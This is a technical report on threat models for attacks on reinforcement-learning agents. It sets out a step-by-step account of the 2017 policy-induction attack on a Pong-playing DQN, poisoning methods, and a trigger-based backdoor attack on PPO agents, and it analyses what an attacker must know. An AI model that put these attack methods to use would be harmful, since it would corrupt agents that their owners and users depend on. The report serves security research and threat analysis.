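# Threat models for attacks on learned agents: what an attacker must know about architecture, reward and update schedule

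## Learned agents and the parts of a threat model

In computer security, a threat model is a statement of an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, against which researchers judge an attack or a defence. An attack that needs a copy of the system's source code poses a different danger from one that any stranger on the network could mount, and researchers use the threat model to specify which kind they mean. The attacker's knowledge is harder to specify for agents that learn by trial and error than for most software. With a spam filter, an attacker might know about the model and the training set. A learned agent has rough equivalents of these, and also a reward that its training tries to maximise, an environment that it acts on, and a schedule on which its parameters change. Any of these can be public while the others are secret.

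### The agent loop and the deep Q-network

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through repeated interaction with an environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state, s, and picks an action, a. The environment then returns a reward, r, which is a single number, and the next state, s'. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, maps observations to actions. The reward function scores each step, but the goal of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time, which may mean passing up a reward now for a larger one later. Researchers write the total as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

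The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterward. An agent that knew the exact value of every action in each state could act optimally by always picking the action with the highest value.

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) described the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates these values with a neural network. In many of the attacks in this literature, the victim (the agent under attack) is a DQN. The network's input is the last four frames of an Atari video game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, feed a layer of 512 units, and the output is one estimated value for each action the game allows. The researchers trained a separate network on each of 49 games,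 with the same architecture, learning algorithm and settings. They chose a convolutional network because the input was images, so an attacker who can see that an agent plays from pixels has a fair first guess at its architecture before probing it.

Training works by comparing the network's estimate with a target:

y = r + γ max Q̂(s', a')

The target is the reward the agent received plus the discounted value of the best action, a', in the next state. Suppose the reward is 1, the best next action has an estimated value of 5, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The target is then 5.95, so if the network currently estimates Q(s, a) at 4, training raises that estimate slightly.

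Mnih and colleagues computed targets with the target network Q̂, a frozen copy of the network that they refreshed every c steps. If the network computed its own targets, an update that raised its estimate for one state would often raise its estimates for the next state too, and so raise the target. They found that this could make the policy oscillate or diverge. Q̂ does not change between refreshes, so anyone who knew its parameters could work out the target for any experience the agent might have. In this report, the update schedule includes the value of c, the time of the last refresh, and slower changes such as retraining an agent already in use.

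The DQN agent learns from random samples of a memory holding the most recent million frames, so an experience that someone tampers with may influence an update much later. During training, the researchers also set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, because scores vary so much between games. Someone watching the on-screen score would therefore not see the rewards the network learned from. The difference is mild and easy to guess in this case, but it shows that an attacker can know the score without knowing the reward function.

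Other agents learn the policy directly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common alternative in the attack papers here, alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and updating the policy on that batch, so it has its own update schedule.

### Adversarial examples, surrogates and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first demonstrations on spam filters to 2004 and the general method for neural networks to 2013. The method uses the gradient to find which small change to each part of the input would raise the model's error fastest, then makes that change up to a fixed limit. Against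 a DQN, the alteration succeeds when it changes which action has the highest estimated value. Computing the gradient exactly requires the model's architecture and parameters, which is why knowledge of the network is so prominent in threat models.

An attacker who lacks the victim's parameters can train a surrogate, a model that stands in for the victim, and compute gradients on that. Training data for a surrogate agent are hard to obtain. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to get them. The attacker can train a new agent from scratch, which requires access to the original training environment, or imitate the victim, which requires either recordings of its observations and actions or the ability to query it.

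Surrogates are useful only because of transfer, the tendency of an input crafted to fool one model to fool another. Nobody has fully explained it. Vassilev and colleagues report that models trained for the same task tend to have overlapping decision boundaries, and that transfer depends on the target's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) conjecture in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a surrogate need not even learn the victim's task if it learns a related one that relies on similar input features. If they are right, hiding the network gives less protection than one might hope.

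### Observation attacks and poisoning

An observation attack changes what a trained agent perceives but not its parameters. The agent acts badly because it is responding to false observations. Poisoning changes what the agent learns from, so it damages the policy, and the damage persists after the attack ends.

Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, use a recommender system that learns from its users to illustrate what a poisoner could tamper with. An attacker could change the reward by blocking or faking a user's click, the state by raising a teenager's recorded age, or the action by inserting a false item into the list of recommendations. These attacks require quite different kinds of access. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, add the environment and the agent's memory of past experience as further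 targets. *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes how tampering with one target can affect others: a false state leads to a different action, which changes the reward and the next state, and these in turn change the policy.

Poisoning an agent differs from poisoning a classifier because the agent's actions affect its training data. A classifier's training set exists before training starts, so an attacker with access to it can plan the whole attack in advance. Sun and colleagues point out that an agent generates its data as it learns, so the attacker can alter only the current batch of experience and has to guess how the altered policy will behave and what data it will collect next. When an agent keeps learning in use, poisoning is also harder to distinguish from an attack on its behavior, since a false observation can mislead the current action and then enter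 a later update.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) specifies all three parts of a threat model. The attacker's goal is to make the victim's total reward as low as possible. Its capability is to add a perturbation, up to a fixed size, to each observation. The paper considers two cases for the attacker's knowledge. In the first, the attacker knows the policy's structure and parameters, the training algorithm and the environment. In the second, it has no access to the policy but can still interact with the environment.

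Attackers' goals vary more than this example suggests. Sun and colleagues separate an attacker who only wants the agent to do badly from one who wants it to learn a particular policy of the attacker's choosing. They consider the first goal harder when the attacker has no prior knowledge of the environment, because the attacker must first find out what counts as doing badly. Behzadan and Munir also include passive attacks, which aim only to extract the agent's reward function, training method or policy. These attacks supply the knowledge that a later active attack needs.

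Capability covers what the attacker can change and how much. Sun and colleagues limit both the size of the alteration within a single round of training and the number of rounds the attacker may alter. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive models, including control of training data, control of test inputs, and query access (submitting inputs and reading the answers). Query access involves both capability and knowledge, because it is an action that attackers use mainly to gain information. This report counts whatever the attacker can observe as knowledge, and only what it can change as capability.

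### White, grey and black boxes

Threat models usually label an attacker's knowledge as white-box, black-box or grey-box. In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, "including the training data, model architecture, and model hyperparameters". A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none. It may be able to query the model, but knows nothing else about how the model's owners trained it. A grey-box attacker falls between the two. It might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data, or it might have data from the same distribution as the training data and know how the system represents its inputs.

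Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and justify white-box analysis as a test against the worst case. Kerckhoffs's principle, set out for military ciphers in 1883, holds that a cryptosystem's security must rest only on the choice of its keys, with everything else treated as public knowledge. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system", which Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, contrasts with security through obscurity. A trained agent has no obvious counterpart to the key, so it isn't clear how far the principle applies to agents.

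The NIST definitions work well enough for classifiers, but with agents, authors have to decide what a white-box attacker knows, and their definitions differ. Sun and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the victim's learning algorithm and current policy but not the environment. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), a white-box attacker has access to the environment's parameters, and a black-box attacker has to estimate them. An attacker who has stolen the victim's network but knows nothing about its environment is therefore white-box in the first paper and black-box in the second.

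"Black-box" alone is no more stable:

- Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, use it for an attacker who does not know how the environment responds to actions.
- *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) withholds the environment, the agent's model and its algorithm, and leaves the attacker only the record of states, actions and rewards.
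- He and colleagues' black-box attacker can practise in the unattacked environment. Their example is a pole-balancing task in which the victim is a PPO agent of unknown design and the attacker trains a DQN as its surrogate.

Inkawhich and colleagues call that last assumption, unlimited access to the victim's environment, "rather unrealistic" and drop it from their own threat models. The 2017 policy induction attack (discussed in the next section) counts as black-box even though its attacker knew the victim's reward function. Success rates reported for black-box attacks can therefore come from attackers with very different knowledge and access.

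### What can be hidden separately

Behzadan and Munir address this with two scales. The first covers information about the agent (its model, parameters, algorithm and reward function) and runs from white-box to black-box. The second covers information about the environment and runs from perfect to imperfect. An attacker might know the rules of Pong completely but see the victim's moves only occasionally, and so be unable to plan far enough ahead to steer the game. Using two scales is a clear improvement, but the first still groups the reward function with the network, and an attacker may know one without the other. A company might publish what its agent is supposed to achieve and keep the network private, or release the network without disclosing the reward.

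Inkawhich and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge further, giving two reasons why ignorance is more complicated for agents than for classifiers. First, the data an agent learns from depend on its own actions, so an attacker cannot approximate them by collecting a similar dataset. Second, the agent and the environment exchange three signals (observations, actions and rewards), any of which may travel over a private channel. In their example, a vehicle sends its camera feed to a server over a wireless network and receives driving commands by another route, while the rewards come from a third source. An eavesdropper might intercept one signal and miss the others.

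They name their threat models after the signals the attacker can read. In all of them, the attacker can intercept and alter the states but has no access to the environment. Under S it sees only states; SR adds rewards, SA adds actions, and SRA adds both. The attacker cannot directly tell winning from losing if rewards are hidden, and does not know which moves the agent has available, or how many, if actions are hidden. In contrast, He and colleagues write that an attacker can typically observe states, actions and rewards, calling this setup "common and easily satisfied in the real world". The vehicle example is a reason to doubt that this is generally true, but neither paper settles the question because both argue from plausibility.

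The snooping models cover signals but not the network or its training. A fuller list would have at least seven entries: states, actions, rewards, the environment, the architecture, the learning algorithm and the update schedule. If each is either visible or hidden, there are 128 combinations, of which the box labels name three. Many combinations are unlikely, and an attacker can infer some facts from others. An attacker who watches states and actions for long enough can train an imitation of the policy without knowing the architecture. Whether the attacker can also infer the reward function from the same observations is a harder question, studied in inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates reward functions from observed behaviour.

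### The FAIL model

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, ran into the same trouble with classifiers. Their example is a commercial malware detector that has a publicly known architecture, proprietary training data, and a mixture of known and undisclosed input features. Security companies, they observe, often keep the features secret and not the algorithm, whereas academic studies of black-box attacks tend to do the reverse. They describe the attacker along four dimensions, each with its own questions:

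- Features: which attributes of the input can the attacker read, and does it see their exact values?
- Algorithms: does the attacker know the class of algorithm, the training procedure and the parameters?
- Instances: how much of the training set does the attacker have, and is that enough to train a good surrogate?
- Leverage: which features can the attacker modify, and with what side effects?

The first three dimensions concern the attacker's knowledge, and the fourth concerns capability. Suciu and colleagues then checked whether papers on published attacks state the attacker's limits on each dimension and test the attack along it. A paper that leaves a relevant limit unstated makes an implicit assumption. When Suciu and colleagues weakened the attacker along these dimensions, an earlier black-box attack that relied on transfer became less effective than its original evaluation had suggested.

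Much of this carries over to agents. Features become observations, algorithms cover the architecture and the learning rule, and leverage extends to any part of the loop the attacker can reach. Instances fit less well, because an agent has no fixed training set that the attacker could hold part of.

The scheme does not include reward. The nearest equivalent in a classifier is the label on a training example, but a label gives the right answer for one input, while a reward scores one step in a sequence whose total matters. Sun and colleagues show how this difference can mislead an attacker. In their example, one action gives a lower reward than another at the first step, so an attacker who considers only the immediate reward lures the agent into taking it. That path then leads to a state with a much higher reward, so the attack helps the agent.

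The other gap is that no dimension records what the attacker knows about when the model is updated. Suciu and colleagues mention models whose owners update them over time, and note that the attacker then needs control over only some of the batches, but they treat this as a question of how to deliver the poison. The update schedule matters a good deal when an agent is still learning. Sun and colleagues' attacker has to act after the agent has gathered a batch of experience and before it updates its policy on that batch. Because the attacker can act in only a limited number of rounds, it must also choose which updates to attack. An attacker working from a surrogate has a related problem, since each update makes the victim differ a little more from the surrogate.

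The table adds reward and timing to the FAIL questions and sets each fact beside the attacks it would mainly serve.

| Fact about the agent | What it gives the attacker | Attack it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| States | Inputs to alter; a view of how the environment changes | Observation attack |
| Actions | Examples for training an imitation of the policy | Observation attack by transfer |
| Reward function | A measure of what hurts the agent; the task for a surrogate | Reward poisoning; observation attack by transfer |
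| Environment | A place to train a surrogate; forecasts of later states | Either kind |
| Architecture and parameters | Exact gradients | White-box observation attack |
| Learning algorithm | A forecast of how altered data will change the policy | Poisoning |
| Update schedule | The moments at which altered data count; the age of a surrogate | Poisoning; observation attack on an agent that is still learning |

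## The 2017 attack on a game-playing agent: what it assumed and what it tested

In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), Behzadan and Munir attacked a DQN while it was learning to play Pong. Their attacker tries to make the victim learn a policy the attacker has chosen, which they call policy induction. They suggest that someone who controlled what a drone learned about avoiding obstacles could make it cause collisions. Their threat model makes assumptions about the victim's architecture, its reward function and the timing of its updates. The experiments show much less about these assumptions than about the attack as a whole.

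### What the attacker knows and can change

Behzadan and Munir describe an attacker with minimal prior information about the victim. It has:

- the type and format of the victim's inputs, such as stacks of game frames
- the victim's reward function, R
- an estimate of how often the victim refreshes its target network
- a guess at the architecture, based on the type of input.

The attacker does not know the exact architecture or the parameters, but the 2017 paper suggests guessing the type of network from its input. Images or video may indicate a convolutional network, and speech a recurrent one (a network that reads a sequence piece by piece and carries information forward). The guess does not reveal the number of layers or their sizes, and it relies on what engineers usually build, which may have changed since 2017.

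Calling this list "minimal" understates what the attacker needs, because knowing the reward function is a substantial requirement. Behzadan and Munir add, in a single sentence, that an attacker who doesn't know the reward function could estimate it through inverse reinforcement learning.

The attacker can change what the victim observes but cannot directly influence the victim's network, reward function or training method. In a video game, it can alter the pixels but not the score. It may alter any part of the image, but each alteration must stay below a fixed size, ε, to avoid detection. The paper's hypothetical examples outside games are rearranging objects and lighting up certain areas with a laser pointer.

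The attacker must also make the change before the victim sees the state. It can do this by predicting the next state, by acting faster than the victim samples its observations, or by delaying the observation. The Pong agent sampled the screen eight times a second, which would give an attacker up to 125 milliseconds to make each change. But the researchers modified the game to let the attacker alter frames, so their experiments do not show whether an outsider could make the change in time.

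Later work suggests that computing time need not prevent such attacks. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) reports an attack that takes about 0.027 milliseconds per observation, compared with about 1.8 milliseconds for earlier attacks. A camera running at 60 frames a second leaves about 17 milliseconds between frames. Getting access to the frames may be harder. The Pong agent's input was its last four frames, and the attacker could perturb all four. In a real system, three of those frames would already have reached the victim, which might have stored clean copies. An attacker who could alter only the newest frame could change only a quarter of the input.

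### The two phases of the attack

In the initialisation phase, before the victim starts to interact with its environment, the attacker trains its own DQN on a reward function r' that reflects the attacker's goal. This training produces the adversarial policy, which the attacker hopes to induce in the victim. The attacker also creates a surrogate of the victim, which Behzadan and Munir call a replica. The replica is a DQN with random initial parameters and its own target network.

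In the exploitation phase, the attacker runs alongside the victim and repeats the same cycle at each step:

1. It observes the state, the victim's action, the reward and the next state, s'.
2. It looks up the action that the adversarial policy would take in s'.
3. It uses the replica's target network to find a small change to s' that gives this action the highest estimated value.
4. It trains the replica on the altered experience.
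5. It reveals the altered state to the victim.
6. After every c observations, it copies the replica's network into the replica's target network.

The altered state affects the victim's learning in two ways. It serves as the next state in the victim's training target, so the victim updates its estimate for the action it just took using a false observation of the result. The victim also uses the altered state to choose its next action. If the alteration transfers from the replica, the victim will tend to choose the action the attacker wants and then learn from the consequences. Behzadan and Munir acknowledge that the attack relies on this choice. A DQN makes fewer random moves as training progresses, so it becomes more likely to take the induced action. They suggest that an agent could defend itself by making more random moves whenever its performance drops.

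The attacker uses the input format and a guess at the architecture to build the replica. The attacker uses the reward to train both the adversarial policy and the replica, but neither use always requires knowing R. An attacker who wants the victim to score badly needs R to write r', but one who wants the victim to drive to a particular place could write r' without it. An attacker who can observe the reward at each step, as the published algorithm assumes, can train the replica without R.

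Although the attacker doesn't know the victim's network, the procedure also relies on several things missing from the stated threat model. The attacker sees every action as well as the states and rewards, which makes it what Inkawhich and colleagues later called an SRA attacker. It must train the adversarial policy in advance, which in practice requires a copy of the game. In their 2018 survey, Behzadan and Munir explicitly give the attacker complete access to the training environment and complete knowledge of it. The attacker must also know that the victim is a DQN, since otherwise it would have no reason to give the replica a target network. Sun and colleagues also say that the paper's black-box attacker knows which learning algorithm the victim uses.

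### Why the refresh period is not enough

The refresh period c matters at the last step of the cycle, when the attacker computes each alteration on the replica's target network. Ideally, that network would have been refreshed as recently as the victim's. Guessing c from convention would be risky because published values vary. Mnih and colleagues set it to 10,000 in the original DQN, while the Atari agent in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses 100.

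Suppose the victim refreshes every 10,000 steps. One attacker wrongly believes the period is 5,000 steps but starts counting when the victim does. Another has the right period but starts counting 2,500 steps late. The table follows both attackers through one of the victim's cycles.

| Attacker | Steps | Victim's copy dates from | Replica's copy dates from | Gap in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong period, same start | 10,000 to 14,999 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
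| Wrong period, same start | 15,000 to 19,999 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Right period, 2,500 late | 10,000 to 12,499 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Right period, 2,500 late | 12,500 to 19,999 | 10,000 | 12,500 | 2,500 |

The attacker with the wrong period has a copy from the right step half the time, and its average gap is 2,500 steps. The attacker with the right period has a larger average gap, 3,750 steps, despite knowing c exactly. Its copy is never from the right step, being 2,500 steps too new for three-quarters of the cycle and 7,500 steps too old for the rest. When the periods are equal and the attacker is d steps late, the average gap is 2d(c − d)/c, which is largest, at c/2, when the attacker is half a cycle late.

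A small error in the attacker's estimate of the period c also grows into a large timing error. If the victim refreshes every 10,000 steps but the attacker assumes 9,900, the attacker's timing drifts by another 100 steps at each refresh. After 50 refreshes, about 500,000 steps into training, it is off by half a cycle.

The threat model therefore doesn't give the attacker enough information to keep the two copies aligned, because it provides only an estimate of the refresh frequency. The attacker also needs to know when at least one refresh took place and, if its estimate is slightly off, to correct its count from time to time. The published algorithm counts from the attacker's first observation, which works if the attacker is present from the beginning and the victim counts in the same way. The agent in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* starts training only after 10,000 steps,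 so a programmer could reasonably count refreshes from either the first step or the first update.

It isn't clear how much a misaligned copy would hurt the attack, but there are some reasons to expect limited damage. The replica starts from different random parameters, so its target network would not match the victim's even if both copies dated from the same step. The attack therefore has to rely on transfer in any case. The victim also stores a million steps and refreshes its target network every 10,000, so it could train on an altered state as many as a hundred refreshes after the attacker computed the alteration. Finally, the victim chooses its actions with its current network, not its target network. These arguments rest on the design of the DQN, however, and only an experiment that varied c could settle the question.

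### The Pong experiments

Behzadan and Munir based their victim agent on the design of Mnih and colleagues, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. Its input was four greyscale frames of 80 by 80 pixels. It could move its paddle up, down or not at all, and it received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 while play continued. Without an attack, it took about 1.5 million iterations, or 16 hours, to win 51% of its games against a modest computer opponent. After two weeks of training, it won more than 80%.

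The researchers first tested whether small changes to the input could mislead the network. They saved the victim's target network at regular intervals during training, and each time drew 100 observations at random from the victim's memory. For each observation, they tried to make the network prefer a randomly chosen action over the one it rated best. They used two standard gradient methods: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters the whole image, and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which alters only the pixels with the most influence on the desired output. JSMA succeeded every time. With a fixed limit on the size of the change, FGSM became less successful as training went on, losing about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations. Both methods had full access to the network, so the results don't show how well an attacker without that access would do.

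The transfer test is more relevant. The researchers trained a second network, with a similar architecture, on the same experience memory, and applied the altered observations from the first test to it. More than 70% of them also affected the second network. With 100 observations, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so transfer is substantial even at the low end. A bigger uncertainty is that the researchers do not say what counted as an effect. The attack works only if the victim prefers one particular action, but the 70% may include cases in which the second network switched to some other action.

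The last experiment combined all the parts of the attack. The attacker's reward was the opposite of the game score, so the adversarial policy was to lose as often as possible. The attacker trained a second DQN on the victim's observations as the replica and used JSMA to compute the alterations. The victim's reward quickly fell below that of an agent under no attack, and the victim kept losing for the rest of the experiment. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) describes the experiment again and reports that the two agents' average rewards diverged after 12 epochs.

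This is good evidence that an attacker with such a close view of the victim can ruin its training, but weaker evidence that the attacker can choose what the victim learns. An agent that has learned nothing also loses at Pong, so a falling score doesn't show whether the victim adopted the adversarial policy or just failed to learn. A clearer test would have been to induce a recognisable but harmless habit, such as keeping the paddle near the top of the screen. The researchers also did not compare their alterations with random noise of the same size. Because the attack never stopped, some of the losses may have come from false observations misleading the victim as it played, rather than from anything it had learned.

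### The assumptions that the experiments did not vary

None of these experiments tested the three assumptions about hidden facts. The second network in the transfer test had a similar architecture to the first, so the test shows that alterations survive a different random starting point and the randomness of training. It doesn't show what would happen if the attacker guessed the wrong number of layers or the wrong type of network. The assumption of a shared experience memory is easier to defend, because an attacker who sees every step would have the same data as the victim. But the 70% figure doesn't measure how an attacker who missed some of those steps would do.

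The attacker knew the reward exactly, since its own reward was the true score with the sign reversed. Behzadan and Munir propose estimating the reward as a fallback, but they did not test this. Estimation would have been easy in Pong anyway, because anyone watching the screen can see who won the point.

The researchers do not report c, and they did not vary it or try to estimate it in any run. They state that the agent trains its network after every 50,000 observations, but that is a different quantity. They also do not say how an attacker would estimate the refresh frequency. A refresh has no immediate visible effect on the victim's behaviour, so the attacker would have to infer refreshes from gradual changes in what the victim learns.

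### Later accounts and variations

Behzadan and Munir, who ran the 2017 attack, give conflicting accounts of what the attacker knew in their 2018 survey. They first write that the attacker "is aware of its reward function, training algorithm, and architecture", referring to the victim. Later in the same discussion, they explain that the attacker needs a replica because it is "not aware of the target's network architecture" or its parameters at every time step. The later passage closely follows the wording of the 2017 paper, so it may be a leftover. A charitable reading is that the first description fits the experiment, in which the researchers knew the architecture, and the second fits the original threat model. Either way, the attack does not prove that an attacker can do without the architecture, because the researchers did not withhold it in the transfer test.

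Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, repeat the 2017 assumptions almost word for word, including the architecture guess and the estimate of the refresh frequency. They ran the black-box training attack on three Atari games, and the ordinary DQN performed worse in all of them. The attack did less damage to agents trained with random noise in their network's parameters, and barely affected them in the game Assault. They tentatively suggest that the noise makes alterations crafted on the replica transfer less well to the victim. If so, the attack's success depends partly on whether the victim trained with parameter noise, which an attacker could not guess from the type of input. All the networks followed the standard DQN configuration, however, so the experiments did not test what happens when the attacker guesses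 the wrong architecture.

Behzadan and Munir's published code, *rl-attack*, comes closer, with an example in which the victim uses parameter noise and the replica does not. But the attack in that example targets an agent that has finished training, and the training-time examples listed with it are all white-box.

*Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) assumes an attacker who knows the weights of the victim's network at every step and only wants the victim to choose wrongly, so the attacker needs neither the reward function nor an adversarial policy. Behzadan and Munir began the attack once the agent was at or close to its best performance, and altered each observation with a fixed probability. In Breakout, DQN agents recovered when that probability was 20% or 40%, but not when it was 80% or 100%. Agents in Pong behaved similarly.

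In the same study, the researchers tested the agents without interference. Those that had trained under the two heavier attacks still played badly, while the others played almost as well as an agent that had never been attacked. Heavy interference during training can therefore damage the policy itself, so that the harm outlasts the attack, at least when the attacker has the weights.

The attack's success depends a good deal on the victim's learning algorithm, which the 2017 threat model takes for granted. Sun and colleagues adapted the 2017 method to agents that learn a policy directly, and tried to make them always go right in two simple control tasks. The method failed in most cases, even with much larger alterations than their own attack needed. They point out that an agent that samples actions from its policy, unlike a DQN, might give the target action a probability of 0.51 and still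 do something else 49% of the time. Their own black-box attacker keeps an imitation of the victim's policy and updates it with the victim's learning algorithm on the same data. It still did damage, but less than an attacker with the real parameters.

No later experiment appears to have varied c while keeping the rest of the attack fixed. Some training-time attacks avoid the issue by giving the attacker other powers. *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker read the victim's network from memory at each step. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker knows neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment behaves, but can change the rewards.

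The closest evidence on timing comes from a failed attempt to transfer an attack from one agent to another. In *Execute Order 66*, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) altered the training observations of PPO agents so that they would play normally until they met a particular cue and then take an action chosen by the attacker. With access to the victim's parameters, altering 5% of the training data in Breakout gave the chosen action an average probability of at least 97% whenever a watermark appeared on the screen. When they computed the alterations on one agent and used them against another, the second agent never took the chosen action, even though they had altered all of the training data. The researchers suggest that the two agents may not have been "perfectly synchronized" in their training, and that different random starting parameters may also have contributed.

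The replica in the Pong attack stayed synchronised much more easily because it trained on the victim's own experience as the victim gathered it. The comparison is loose, because PPO has no target network and Foley and colleagues were attempting more precise control. Still, it suggests that the 2017 attack's success may have depended more on this continuous access to the victim's experience than on its assumptions about architecture or refresh frequency.

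## Theory: what can be known about a hidden reward or learning rule

In their 2017 attack, Behzadan and Munir assumed that the attacker knew the victim's reward function, but wrote that an unknown one "can be estimated" through inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy, or a record of its actions, and infers a reward function that would explain it.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) proposed three algorithms for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In each case, the observed policy is optimal under many different reward functions. To choose among them, they suggested favouring the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the most. An attacker who uses this method will get an estimate, but has no guarantee that the victim trained on anything like it.

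### Why behaviour does not determine a reward

A constant reward explains any behaviour, since every policy then earns the same. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention this as a pathological case, but more plausible rewards can be just as hard to tell apart. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes nothing about which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that the same is true of a less obvious change, potential-based shaping. Give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for any state that ends the task. Then add to each reward the discounted potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current one:

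r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Over an episode, each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. After discounting, these terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The agent cannot affect that term, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Suppose a delivery robot with a discount factor γ of 0.9 starts at a depot. It can drive straight to the customer, or go to a warehouse first and deliver a more valuable load. In the last column of the table, the reward is shaped with a potential of 10 at the warehouse and 0 elsewhere.

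| State | Action | Next state | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Direct road | Customer (end) | 5 | 5 |
| Depot | Warehouse road | Warehouse | 0 | 9 |
| Warehouse | Deliver | Customer (end) | 10 | 0 |
| Warehouse | Return | Depot | 0 | −10 |

Going through the warehouse is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the true reward and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the shaped one. The direct road is worth 5 under both. At the warehouse, delivering beats returning by 1.9 under both (10 against 8.1 with the true reward, 0 against −1.9 with the shaped one). The robot should therefore behave identically, although the shaped column suggests that the goal is to reach the warehouse and that delivering is worth nothing.

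Ng and colleagues also proved that any other addition to the reward may change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. An attacker who watches a victim in only one environment has even more candidate reward functions to consider, because other additions can leave the optimal policy in that environment unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that optimal behaviour in a fixed environment narrows the reward only to those functions that make the same actions optimal. The attacker can't tell whether an action the victim never takes is slightly worse than the one it chose or disastrous.

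This is an obstacle for an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible, because watching a perfect player shows which moves are best but not which of the others is worst. Scaling and shaping are less of a problem. The Pong attacker's method of training on the reversed reward would still have worked with a scaled and shaped reward, because the potentials cancel in the same way after the sign changes.

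### Observations that narrow the answer

An agent that sometimes takes inferior actions reveals more than a perfect one. Cao and colleagues study agents that maximise reward plus a bonus, scaled by a coefficient λ, for keeping their choices varied. Such an agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's value, so the frequencies of two actions reveal the difference in their values. If λ is 1 and the agent takes one action 90% of the time and the other 10%, the first is worth about 2.2 more (the natural logarithm of 9).

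Some ambiguity remains even if the attacker knows these probabilities exactly. Cao and colleagues prove that one can pick any value v(s) for each state and find exactly one reward that fits both those values and the observed policy π:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

Here E[v(s')] is the average value of the next state. The paper explains the result by counting. With three states and two actions in each, the reward consists of six numbers. The two probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only three independent facts, which leaves three of the reward numbers undetermined. The formula also requires λ. Doubling both the rewards and λ would produce the same behaviour, so an attacker who doesn't know λ cannot recover the scale of the reward either.

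Many practical methods do return a single answer. According to Cao and colleagues, this is often because they tacitly assume that the agent is short-sighted, which amounts to making v the same in every state. That assumption would be a poor one for an agent like the delivery robot, which gives up an immediate 5 for a later 10.

To separate immediate rewards from future ones, the attacker needs to observe agents acting on the same reward under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same reward is enough to identify it up to an added constant, if their discount factors or environments differ sufficiently. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that two environments are not enough if shaping in each can lead to the same altered reward, because the observations then fit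 both that reward and the original. Small errors in the observed policies can also cause large errors in the inferred reward when the equations are poorly conditioned.

A task with a fixed deadline can provide similar variety, because the agent's choices change as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues show that observing these choices can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward function doesn't change over time, the observer knows the final reward, and the agent's actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

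An attacker who can alter the environment might create the second set of conditions itself, but it would gain the new information only after the victim retrained. The proof requires a policy that is optimal in each environment, and a deployed agent with frozen parameters would keep applying its old policy after the change.

Skalse and colleagues work out what several other kinds of data would reveal if the observer had an unlimited amount of them.

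| What the attacker observes | What it still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any difference that leaves the same actions optimal |
| A randomised policy with a known noise level | Shaping; how an action's reward varies with the state it leads to |
| The exact total reward of every possible episode | Shaping with zero potential at the start; rewards the agent can never reach |
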